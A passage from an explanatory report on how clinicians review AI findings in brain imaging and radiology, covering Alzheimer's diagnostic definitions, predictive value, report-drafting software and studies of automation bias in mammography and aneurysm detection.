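| Memory loss, positive amyloid scan | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease, if testing confirms a recognised pattern of deficits |
| Normal cognition, positive amyloid scan | Alzheimer's disease without symptoms | At risk of Alzheimer's disease |

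The International Working Group makes exceptions for healthy people who are almost certain to develop symptoms, including carriers of some rare inherited mutations and people whose PET scans show both amyloid and tau that has spread through the outer layer of the brain. It calls their condition presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease.

Jack and colleagues argue that doctors routinely diagnose other diseases before symptoms appear, and that treatment generally works best early. They accept that over half of people newly diagnosed in their mid-70s may never have symptoms, but they say this is because people die of something else first, not because the disease is harmless. They point to people with Down syndrome, whose symptoms begin on average in their mid-50s, when fewer people die of other causes. In this group, 95% develop dementia.

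Dubois and colleagues reply that Down syndrome and the inherited mutations follow a fairly predictable course, but that amyloid in most older people does not. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, 1.7 times the risk of a man without it. The workgroup's figure of "nearly half" is higher partly because it counts people who develop any symptoms, while the 21.9% counts only dementia. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Blood-Based Biomarker Panels*, a commentary on blood tests, reports that even among healthy people in their seventies with both amyloid and tau, fewer than 20% develop dementia within five years.

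Dubois and colleagues also object that a purely biological definition would multiply diagnoses. As tests for alpha-synuclein and TDP-43 improve, a doctor could tell a person with normal cognition that she has two or three neurodegenerative diseases.

The two groups disagree less about what doctors should do today. Both advise against testing people with normal cognition for these proteins outside research. Jack and colleagues also want a clinician to supervise every test, and say the biological diagnosis supports but does not replace the clinical evaluation of people with cognitive impairment. *Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, which compares the two sets of criteria, finds agreement that for now a clinical diagnosis is useful for medical decisions only once a person has symptoms.

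The choice of definition changes what a reviewer must add to an AI finding. Under the biological definition, an AI finding that an amyloid scan is positive is almost a diagnosis. The reviewer has to confirm that the scan is adequate and the result correct, and then work out how much of the memory loss the disease explains. Under the International Working Group's definition, no imaging software could make the diagnosis, however accurate it was, because somebody has to examine the person. *From clinical judgment to biology*, a clinician's opinion piece, calls this the more prudent rule for practice. It is also the safer rule for human review, because a reviewer who never looked into the patient's symptoms could not complete the diagnosis. Under the biological definition, nobody might notice the omission.

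### How often a positive result is right

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs in people whose true condition researchers already know. A patient with a positive result wants to know something else: how likely is it that the result is true? The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true:

Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

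The chance that a person with a sign of disease in a scan has the disease also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 people.

| Share who have the disease | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
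| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If half of a group of 1,000 people have the disease, the program finds 450 of the 500 who are ill and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 who are not, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. If only 5% have it, the program finds 45 of the 50 who are ill but wrongly flags 95 of the 950 who are not, so a positive result is right 45 times out of 140, or about 32%. The program wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups, but the second group has far more healthy people, so more of its positive results are false.

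Negative results are more likely to be correct when the disease is rarer. In the group where 5% are ill, 855 of the 860 negative results are correct, or 99.4%, compared with 90% in the group where half are ill. Partly for this reason, software may be better suited to setting normal scans aside than to confirming a diagnosis in people who are unlikely to be ill.

A manufacturer could raise the positive predictive value by improving the specificity, but the specificity would have to rise to about 99.5% for a positive result to be right 90% of the time when 5% of the people scanned have the disease.

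More evidence about the patient can have much of the same effect. Suppose the 140 people with positive results take a second test, which also has 90% sensitivity and specificity and whose errors are unrelated to the program's. About 41 of the 45 people with the disease test positive again, as do about 10 of the 95 without it. About 81% of the people who test positive on both tests have the disease, up from 32% after the first test alone. A memory test could serve as the second test. A second program that measured the hippocampi on the same MRI would add much less, since a blurred image that caused an error in one program would probably cause an error in the other.

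### Signs that nobody was looking for

Hospitals scan many brains because of headaches, falls or dizziness. If volumetry software runs automatically on every brain MRI, it will also measure the hippocampi of people nobody suspected of having dementia. This in effect screens them for dementia without a doctor having decided to do so.

In the Norwegian data, fewer than 8% of people aged 58 to 69 had the brain changes of Alzheimer's. If a flag detected those changes with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at most 44% of the people it flagged in that age group would have them. Hippocampal volume is probably a good deal less accurate than that in early disease. The same flag would be right much more often in a memory clinic, where a doctor has already found a reason for concern.

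Amyloid PET produces fewer unexpected findings of this kind because doctors order it to look for amyloid. When AI unexpectedly flags brain shrinkage on an MRI, the radiologist can confirm the measurement and describe the shrinkage without naming a disease. The referring doctor can then ask the patient and family about memory problems. If they have noticed none and a cognitive test is normal, the patient has no symptoms to attribute to Alzheimer's.

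### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A false or premature diagnosis can frighten someone who will never have dementia. Dubois and colleagues warn of psychological and social harm, though they also cite many studies on the safety of telling healthy people their amyloid results. They add that it matters how doctors explain the result, including whether they make clear that having amyloid is not the same as having Alzheimer's disease. The findings on safety may not apply to a patient who first reads the words "Alzheimer's disease" in an online copy of her scan report.

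The label can also cause trouble outside the clinic. According to the editorial *What is "biological Alzheimer's disease"?* (2024), everyone still understands Alzheimer's disease as a synonym for dementia. Drivers in the United Kingdom must tell the licensing authority if they have dementia, and long-term care insurers in the United States can reject applicants because of their medical history. Having "Alzheimer's disease" on their record could therefore count against a person whose memory and judgement are normal.

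A patient with the wrong diagnosis could receive an antibody drug and risk swelling or bleeding in the brain with little prospect of benefit. Doctors are supposed to confirm that a patient has amyloid before prescribing these drugs. This protects people who have none, but not the 14 patients in the earlier example who had amyloid and memory loss from another cause. They might also go without treatment for the real cause, such as depression or a build-up of fluid in the brain.

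A missed or late diagnosis can also harm the patient. The antibody drugs are for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, so a patient whose doctor spends two years treating her for depression may no longer qualify. Dubois and colleagues think patients are highly unlikely to recover lost function once the damage to the brain's networks is severe. The patient may also lose the chance to decide, while she still can, who should manage her money and what care she wants. She may keep driving after it has become dangerous.

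These harms are not the same for everyone. The 72-year-old woman already has symptoms, so a delay could make her miss a treatment. For someone with normal cognition, waiting does much less harm as long as there is no approved treatment to miss. There was none for people without symptoms when Jack and colleagues wrote in 2024, but drug trials were under way. If one of those drugs proves effective, overlooking amyloid in a healthy person will do much more harm, and the case for looking for it will be stronger.

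## How does a clinician review an AI finding in practice?

Clinicians can correct only the mistakes they are in a position to see. If the software's marks are on the screen from the start, radiologists can reject them, but they never form an opinion without them. If the software only sorts the reading list, they may not learn that it missed a bleed until they open the scan hours later. Hospitals combine software and human readers in five main ways:

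| Arrangement | Who reads first | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| AI findings shown during the reading | Software | Radiologist |
| AI findings shown after the radiologist has answered | Radiologist | The same radiologist, who may change the answer |
| AI as one of two independent readers | Neither sees the other's answer | A third reader, or a discussion, if they disagree |
| AI orders the worklist | Software, for urgency only | Radiologist, once the scan's turn comes |
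| AI drafts the report | Software | The radiologist who signs |

### Which errors the human can catch

Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft from the UK professional body, the software finishes its analysis before the human reader starts. Radiologists who see AI findings during the reading are well placed to catch false marks and bad outlines, but they catch unmarked abnormalities only if they search the rest of the image as carefully as they would have without the software. (The marks can also sway their judgement, an effect called automation bias.)

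Radiologists who record their own findings before seeing the AI's can catch their own oversights as well as the software's false marks, and any later change of mind is on record. The second look takes time, however, and doesn't reveal abnormalities that both the radiologist and the software missed. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), an evaluation of a model that interprets CT scans, radiologists gave a fairly low average rating, 2.60, to the statement that the AI had found something they had missed. They said they had reviewed each case carefully and missed nothing.

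Breast screening often uses two independent readers. When a third reader settles their disagreements, this arbitration can catch only errors that the two do not share. Suppose the two readers are a radiologist and AI software, and that 1,000 mammograms include 10 cancers. Each reader finds 8 cancers, 7 of which are the same, and those 7 women are called back. The third reader reviews the 2 cancers that only one reader found, and may still wrongly dismiss them. Nobody reviews the tenth cancer, which both readers missed. Likewise, the third reader can stop a false alarm raised by one reader, but not one raised by both.

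When software orders the worklist, radiologists discover a false alarm as soon as they open the flagged scan, but they discover a miss only when they reach that scan in its usual turn. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) ran such software in the background on 97,651 X-rays from a US hospital group, without showing anyone its flags. It flagged 78 X-rays for an unexpected collapsed lung, and the radiologists' reports confirmed 56 of them. The software produced a flag in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists called the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. However, it missed nine of the 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria for urgency, and in live use those nine patients would have waited while radiologists read the flagged scans first. Radiologists had described eight of those nine collapsed lungs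 as small, suspected or uncertain, so the wait might have done little harm.

The Royal College of Radiologists prefers that an urgent AI finding move the scan up the worklist for fast reading, and that the radiologist decide whether to send a critical alert. This way, a person reads the scan before the AI finding affects treatment.

### One scan, from the scanner to the memory clinic

The 72-year-old woman's hospital shows AI findings during the reading. (Her case and its figures are invented.) The technologist looks through the images while the patient is still in the scanner and sees that movement has blurred one series. The technologist repeats it, and the new images are better but still imperfect.

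The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which was put to the College's council for adoption, asks hospitals to train technologists to judge whether an image is good enough for the software and to fix it if not. It also encourages manufacturers to tell users when their software has rejected a scan, and why. The quality check is of little use if staff assume that any scan the software accepts must be good, because software can return a precise volume from a blurred image.

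The software returns a one-page report. It measures the hippocampi at 5.6 millilitres, the 4th percentile for her age and sex, and places the right parietal lobe at the 3rd percentile. Everything else is in the normal range. The MRI images follow, with a coloured outline round each region.

The radiologist opens those images and follows the outlines from slice to slice. The hippocampal outlines fit, so he accepts that measurement. He rejects the parietal measurement because its outline stops short of the brain's surface, where some blur remains, making the reported volume too small. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) similarly recommends treating automated ultrasound measurements as preliminary, confirming that the markers are in the right place and the value is plausible, and measuring again by hand if in doubt. Measuring by hand is harder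 on an MRI, because redrawing a brain region takes far longer than moving two markers on an ultrasound image.

This check can easily become a formality, because the percentile is at the top of the page while the outlines are spread over dozens of images. A radiologist who reads the percentile, glances at the hippocampi and agrees that they look small has not checked the measurement, and would have missed the parietal error.

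Next he compares the scan with one from four years ago, when she had a fall. Her hippocampi were visibly larger then. The old scan lets him see change over time, which the percentile doesn't show because it only compares her with other women. If her hippocampi had been just as small four years ago, before she had any symptoms, he would suspect that they had always been small. The old scan came from a different machine, so he judges the change by eye rather than measuring it.

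He also looks for things the volumetry software does not measure, such as tumours, strokes, bleeding around the brain and a build-up of fluid. He finds mild damage from small blood vessel disease. A radiologist who opened the scan only to confirm the software's results might have missed it.

He reports that the hippocampi are small for her age and smaller than they were four years ago, that there is mild blood-vessel damage, and that the appearance is compatible with Alzheimer's disease but not specific to it. He adds that movement made the parietal measurement unreliable, then signs the report. If the hospital's system pasted the software's results into every report, the parietal figure would stay in unless he deleted it. His signature does not show whether he checked the outlines.

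At the memory clinic, the neurologist reads the report alongside the family's account, the memory tests and the blood results. The tests show that hints do little to help the woman remember. The neurologist decides that the evidence justifies an amyloid PET scan, but not a diagnosis.

The referring clinician's own check becomes a formality if she counts opinions instead of evidence. Her request suggested Alzheimer's, the software found small hippocampi and the radiologist agreed. That is one suspicion and one measurement, which one person checked, though it may feel like three separate opinions supporting the same diagnosis. If something did not fit, such as small hippocampi in a patient with normal memory tests, she and the radiologist would need to discuss it.

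### What a drafted report changes

Some software now writes the radiologist's report as well. In 2026, the FDA gave breakthrough designation to several such products for chest X-rays. The designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency, flexible trial designs where appropriate and priority review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). It does not authorise the company to sell the product.

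A model from Cognita, owned by the large US practice Radiology Partners, received the FDA's breakthrough device designation in March. Aidoc announced one for its First Read tool in June. Aidoc's designation covers detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, although *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool that would write preliminary reports for more than 100 findings. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced a third company's designation in November.

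Radiologists already use these drafts on a large scale under research protocols. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, a press release from Cognita's parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, reports a total of nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, with more than 37,000 added each day.

An AI draft gives the radiologist a description of the image that they would otherwise write themselves after looking at it. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that the radiologist's job changes from dictating the report to quality control, which means making edits and reviewing statements. He called this "a very challenging problem", given how long some reports are.

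Suppose an AI draft reads: "Small amount of fluid beside the left lung. Heart size normal. No collapsed lung." The radiologist can check each sentence against the X-ray and will find that the fluid is on the right. But the X-ray also shows a nodule partly hidden behind the heart, which the draft does not mention. To find it, the radiologist has to read the whole image as if there were no draft, then compare their own findings with the text.

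AI reports may omit findings more often than they include false ones. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. In one large chest X-ray study, readers judged that unedited AI reports had missed something in 18.5% of ratings and contained a false finding in 11.3%. Radiologists' own reports did slightly better, at 17.8% and 9.7%. The readers found 70.5% of the AI reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. The same readers rated the same cases repeatedly, so these percentages do not represent separate patients. Huang, Zhu and Ni judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

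A draft can also include a finding the radiologist would have missed. Harrison.ai reports that, in its own validation, drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 types of finding. The drafts left out the other 37%, so reading them would not have helped a radiologist catch those.

According to Mosaic's release, 91.2% of its chest X-ray drafts were free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original radiologists' reports. The expert reviewers did not know which were which, a good precaution, but they saw only cases in which the draft, the original report or both had flagged a finding. If both missed the only abnormality on an X-ray, the reviewers would not have seen the case.

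False statements can be hard to notice because the text is fluent. For example, "A 6 mm nodule in the left upper lobe" is just as convincing when the nodule is actually 12 mm across. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford University who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and can still invent findings.

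Radiologists also miss errors when finding them is their only task. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers altered 200 reports by introducing omissions, additions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending and resident radiologists caught 80.0%.

Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily mean that someone checks the AI's draft carefully. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited AI drafts and a senior radiologist finalised them. Juniors' reports scored slightly higher for quality when they started from a draft than when they wrote their own, 4.36 against 4.12. But the junior could rely on the senior to correct the draft while the senior assumes the junior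 has already checked it, so both could skip the same check. Heavy workloads make this more likely. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, which leaves less than five minutes per report in an eight-hour day, even if they do nothing else.

Regulators treat a draft report differently from a mark on the image. In September 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported the clearance of software that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is derived from a foundation model, the broad kind of model that also underlies the drafting tools. In the European Union, a2z Radiology AI announced in November that it had certification for software that supports report drafting on CT scans, including head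 scans. The doctor must still review the complete scan independently.

### Reading time

AI has made some reading tasks faster and others slower:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a brain MRI, in a study cited by Huang, Zhu and Ni | 61 s | 53 s | 13% less |
| Documenting an X-ray (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues) | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 15.5% less |
| Reading a CT scan and preparing the report (*NV-Reason-CT*) | 26.25 min | 13.13 min | 50% less |
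| Editing the report's conclusion, in a study cited by Huang, Zhu and Ni | 12.20 s | 18.29 s | 50% more |

The X-ray result is the most informative because it comes from ordinary patient care. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft with the same number that those radiologists had reported earlier without one. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed over the period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the difference. But the draft was optional, and the radiologists may have used it mostly where it helped.

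The CT saving is far less certain. The radiologists reported the times themselves, and they seem to have read each scan by hand before they used the AI. Already knowing the scan would have made the second reading quicker.

Radiologists took longer to edit conclusions drafted by a model than those drafted by radiologists. They changed an average of 12.32 words in the model's drafts, compared with 5.74 in the radiologists' drafts.

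Software that marks abnormalities can also slow radiologists down. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz says radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is true. He thinks draft reports save quite a bit of time and mental effort because radiologists don't start with a blank page.

The companies report larger savings than the X-ray study found. Harrison.ai claims 49% less reporting time in a pilot study. Mosaic claims efficiency gains of 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays. AuntMinnie earlier reported Mosaic's figure for its chest X-ray model as 18%. No independent group has confirmed these figures.

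Saving half a minute could harm the patient if the time comes from looking at the image less rather than typing less. In the X-ray study, radiologists revised the software's drafts, with changes equal to about 31% of the words in the typical chest X-ray draft and about 63% in drafts for other parts of the body. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with a draft and 16 of those without. These results suggest that the time saved came mostly from typing, although corrections are so rare that they would reveal only a large change in quality.

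### What professional bodies ask for

The American College of Radiology says reviewers should be licensed doctors who could do the same work without the software, and who have learned to use it and judge whether its output is valid. A neurologist who could not interpret a brain MRI alone would therefore not qualify to review the volumetry, however well she knew the patient. The College also wants reviewers to understand how the scanner, image quality, patient characteristics and disease frequency affect the software's results. It wants hospitals to test a product on their own scans and retrain users after every new version. This guidance does not set a legal standard of care.

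Who may sign a report varies by country. Elnaeem notes that trained sonographers in the United Kingdom issue their own ultrasound reports, while in the United States the interpreting doctor signs. The College's condition that the reviewer be able to do the work unaided would fit the British system, but its requirement that the reviewer be a doctor would not.

The Royal College of Radiologists wants the software to show the reviewer, with every result, which abnormalities it looked for and its sensitivity and specificity for each. The list matters most when the software finds nothing. "No abnormality detected" on a head CT might mean only that the software found no bleed, fracture or stroke, if those were all it looked for. A hospital could use its own records to add the positive predictive value in its patients, which can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone.

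The draft also says radiologists should be able to switch the AI marks on and off. Trainees should form their own interpretation before they see any AI analysis, because seeing it early could anchor their judgement and they might never learn to read the image alone. Qualified radiologists, however, would have the AI results before they begin. Their learning is less at risk, but experience does not necessarily protect them from anchoring, and the draft warns of anchoring when a radiologist has reported before the AI result arrives. Hospitals could hide the marks from everyone at first, though this would probably reduce the time the software saves.

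The Royal College of Radiologists and the American College of Radiology both want a human to review text written by AI. The Royal College requires radiologists to verify such reports for accuracy and context. The American College advises against passing on or permanently storing AI results before a qualified reviewer has worked them into the report. It also warns that a wrong result in an online patient record could cause anxiety or lead someone to act on it. If the 72-year-old woman had found the software's page in her record before the report, she would have seen two brain regions marked as abnormal, one of them by mistake.

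### What happens to rejected findings

After the radiologist rejects the parietal measurement, the hospital has to decide what to do with that information. At the European Congress of Radiology on 5 March, AI consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project that aims to let radiologists reject a wrong AI finding from within the image-viewing system (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). "But there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected," he said.

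Few rejections seem to get that far. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and consultant, told the session that busy radiologists are unlikely to search a manual for an email address to report a single case. Some attendees worried that a record of disagreement with the AI could be used against them. Harvey estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports. Many are harmless, but he thinks manufacturers should collect them all. He said published safety data make the software look very safe because very few people publish such reports.

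If the software processes 200 scans a day, a disagreement rate of 5% to 10% would mean 10 to 20 cases a day. Harvey would look for trends instead of judging single cases. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the software, the software probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it cannot establish who is right, because the one radiologist who keeps rejecting measurements might be the only one who checks the outlines.

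Accepted findings need the same attention. The American College of Radiology wants hospitals to log acceptances as well as rejections and overrides, and to decide in advance who may take a product out of use. Mosaic says it tracks how often radiologists keep or change its drafts and how long they take to sign, partly to identify over-reliance. If a radiologist accepts every draft within seconds, the software may be excellent or the radiologist may have stopped checking it, and someone has to review the images again to find out which.

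A rejected finding can also stay in the patient's file. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that some software sends its results as a copy of the image with the marks permanently embedded. The College still accepts this format but prefers removable marks. If the 72-year-old woman has another MRI in two years, the next radiologist may open the old software page, see a parietal lobe at the 3rd percentile, and compare the new measurement with a figure that a colleague had rejected.

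## How often do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

To measure how often radiologists catch the software's mistakes, researchers show them images with wrong answers from the software. The researchers either choose cases the software got wrong or alter its answers. In three of these experiments with mammograms, radiologists gave the right answer in roughly a fifth to a half of the cases where the software was wrong. The software did not cause all of the failures, because radiologists also make mistakes without it.

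### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as accepting a false mark on a normal scan, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a tumour because the software left it unmarked. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) adds a related effect called anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. For example, a radiologist might realise that the software's measurement is too low but correct it by too little because they started from that number.

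The opposite error is under-reliance, or dismissing correct advice. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, define it as disagreeing with the AI after little or no reflection. A radiologist who rejects a correct mark after studying it carefully has still made a mistake, but it doesn't count as under-reliance by this definition.

When the software and the reader both get a case wrong, the reader might have been wrong anyway. Researchers can only work out the software's influence if they also know how well readers do on the same images without it.

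### Twelve wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

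| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Bias score when the suggestion was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the very experienced ones five or six. All three groups followed some wrong suggestions, but they also disagreed with about one in five correct ones. The researchers' bias score measures how strongly readers leaned towards a suggestion that was too high.

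The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, 30% of those in the main set were wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also did not test the radiologists without AI, so the figure of about 80% does not measure how well they read mammograms on their own. Correct suggestions probably raised it, in which case the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by less than the fall from 80% to 20% implies.

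### Cancers the software did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial Lunit product. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 false alarms.

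For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of them alone and five or six with AI. Readers always used the AI in their second reading, when they had already seen the cases, but that should, if anything, have helped them find more cancers.

By contrast, readers did better with AI on normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked as suspicious. They correctly cleared 39% of these with AI and 21% without it. Low scores may have reassured them, since the software marks any region that scores at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. If low scores did reassure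 readers, the same trust in the software that led them to miss cancers also helped them avoid some false alarms.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, infers from this that the readers searched less of the image. But the rate fell by only 6%, while the readers missed almost half the cancers they had found alone. They may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

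Eye tracking in other studies shows no consistent pattern. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they found cancer more accurately. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, readers took longer and looked at more of the lungs when boxes marked suspected lesions.

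In a larger experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) also found that radiologists dropped correct suspicions of cancer. The experiment used mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and suspicious cases were settled by discussion. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had detected without it and detected 16 they had missed without it.

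After seeing the AI results, the readers changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only six from normal to suspicious. About two-thirds of the 168 changes were right because the woman was healthy, but in 57 the readers dismissed a cancer. Readers in one of the two reader positions dropped 29% of suspected distortions in the breast tissue but only 8% of suspected calcifications, which are usually easier to see.

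### False alarms in brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms on brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst. Nine radiologists examined 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries with and without mdbrain, a commercial program. The program put at least one false mark on ten of the scans. Most of these marks were on normal loops or branches of an artery.

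Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm. When they could see the AI's marks, they did so for only 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places instead of nine. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, which could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

The marks did help the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. But Kim and colleagues chose the scans for their false alarms and correct marks, so the experiment reveals little about aneurysms the software misses. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very few, and they were not much concerned about misses. Some also said that having AI results encourages complacency.

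Reviewers can notice an AI's mistake and still act on it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an aneurysm the AI had marked, for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was there. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) measured something similar in 20 trainee radiologists, who assessed invented breast cases alongside AI risk estimates. When the estimate was wrong, the trainees often still put the case in the right BI-RADS category, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Only 4.3% of assessments had the wrong category and the right management. Scoring only the categories would have counted these trainees as having caught the mistake.

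### Errors in drafted conclusions

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026) tested a language model that suggested diagnoses based on the written findings in brain MRI reports. Radiologists could revise their own diagnosis after seeing the model's suggestion. They changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 correctly and 24 wrongly. Junior radiologists changed 30% of their diagnoses and senior radiologists changed 21%.

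These figures do not give a catch rate, because they leave out the wrong suggestions that radiologists rejected. The earlier test in which senior radiologists found 89.3% of planted errors comes closer, but finding errors was their only task. Radiologists with drafts to sign have other things to do, so they probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work.

### Why some studies find much less bias

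Rosbach and colleagues studied automation bias in pathology rather than radiology. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. They found an automation bias rate of only 7%, counting cases in which wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct first estimate. Earlier research they cite from other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

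These rates are low partly because of what the researchers divided by. The 7% is apparently a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* (2026) describes a mammography experiment, led by Pesapane, in which radiologists followed 36.1% of the wrong suggestions they saw before deciding. Only 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so as a share of all cases the rate would be about 11%.

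In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists changed their BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings after seeing the AI's results. They then agreed more often with experts about which breasts looked suspicious enough to act on, and their sensitivity rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. But the trainees could see their own first answers, which may have discouraged changes. The study also had no group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the improvement might have come from a second look. The results are reassuring about the AI's overall influence, but they provide little evidence about what trainees do when the AI is wrong.

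Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, deliberately tested a poor system. It had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. In the study, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each looked at three examinations. Feedback from the AI improved their accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at examinations that showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the AI fell as the study went on.

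An experiment on double reading offers a closer look at checking itself. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists the results of a first reader, who was a radiologist in about half the cases and AI in the rest. These are the combined results for each breast:

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader changed it |
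|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers failed to catch most of the cancers that the first reader had missed, and they kept about half of the false alarms. They rarely dismissed a real cancer that the first reader had found, but Sossavi and colleagues attribute all 13 of those dismissals to cases where the AI had read first. If the AI made half of the 316 correct findings, the second readers dismissed about 8% of the AI's correct findings.

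The readers were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague, mostly by removing false alarms. They dismissed false alarms more often when these looked less convincing, rejecting 63% of the AI's false alarms over large calcifications but only 21% of those over harmless masses.

### Experience and time pressure

Experience helps reviewers catch some kinds of AI mistake, but not all. Very experienced readers did best in Dratsch's experiment and were unaffected by the false aneurysm marks. In Pesapane's experiment, low-experience readers followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions they saw before deciding, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, though each group had only two radiologists. But Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed almost half the cancers they had found without the AI. Experts may be able to recognise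 that a falsely marked artery is normal, but they have no mark to check when the AI misses a tumour.

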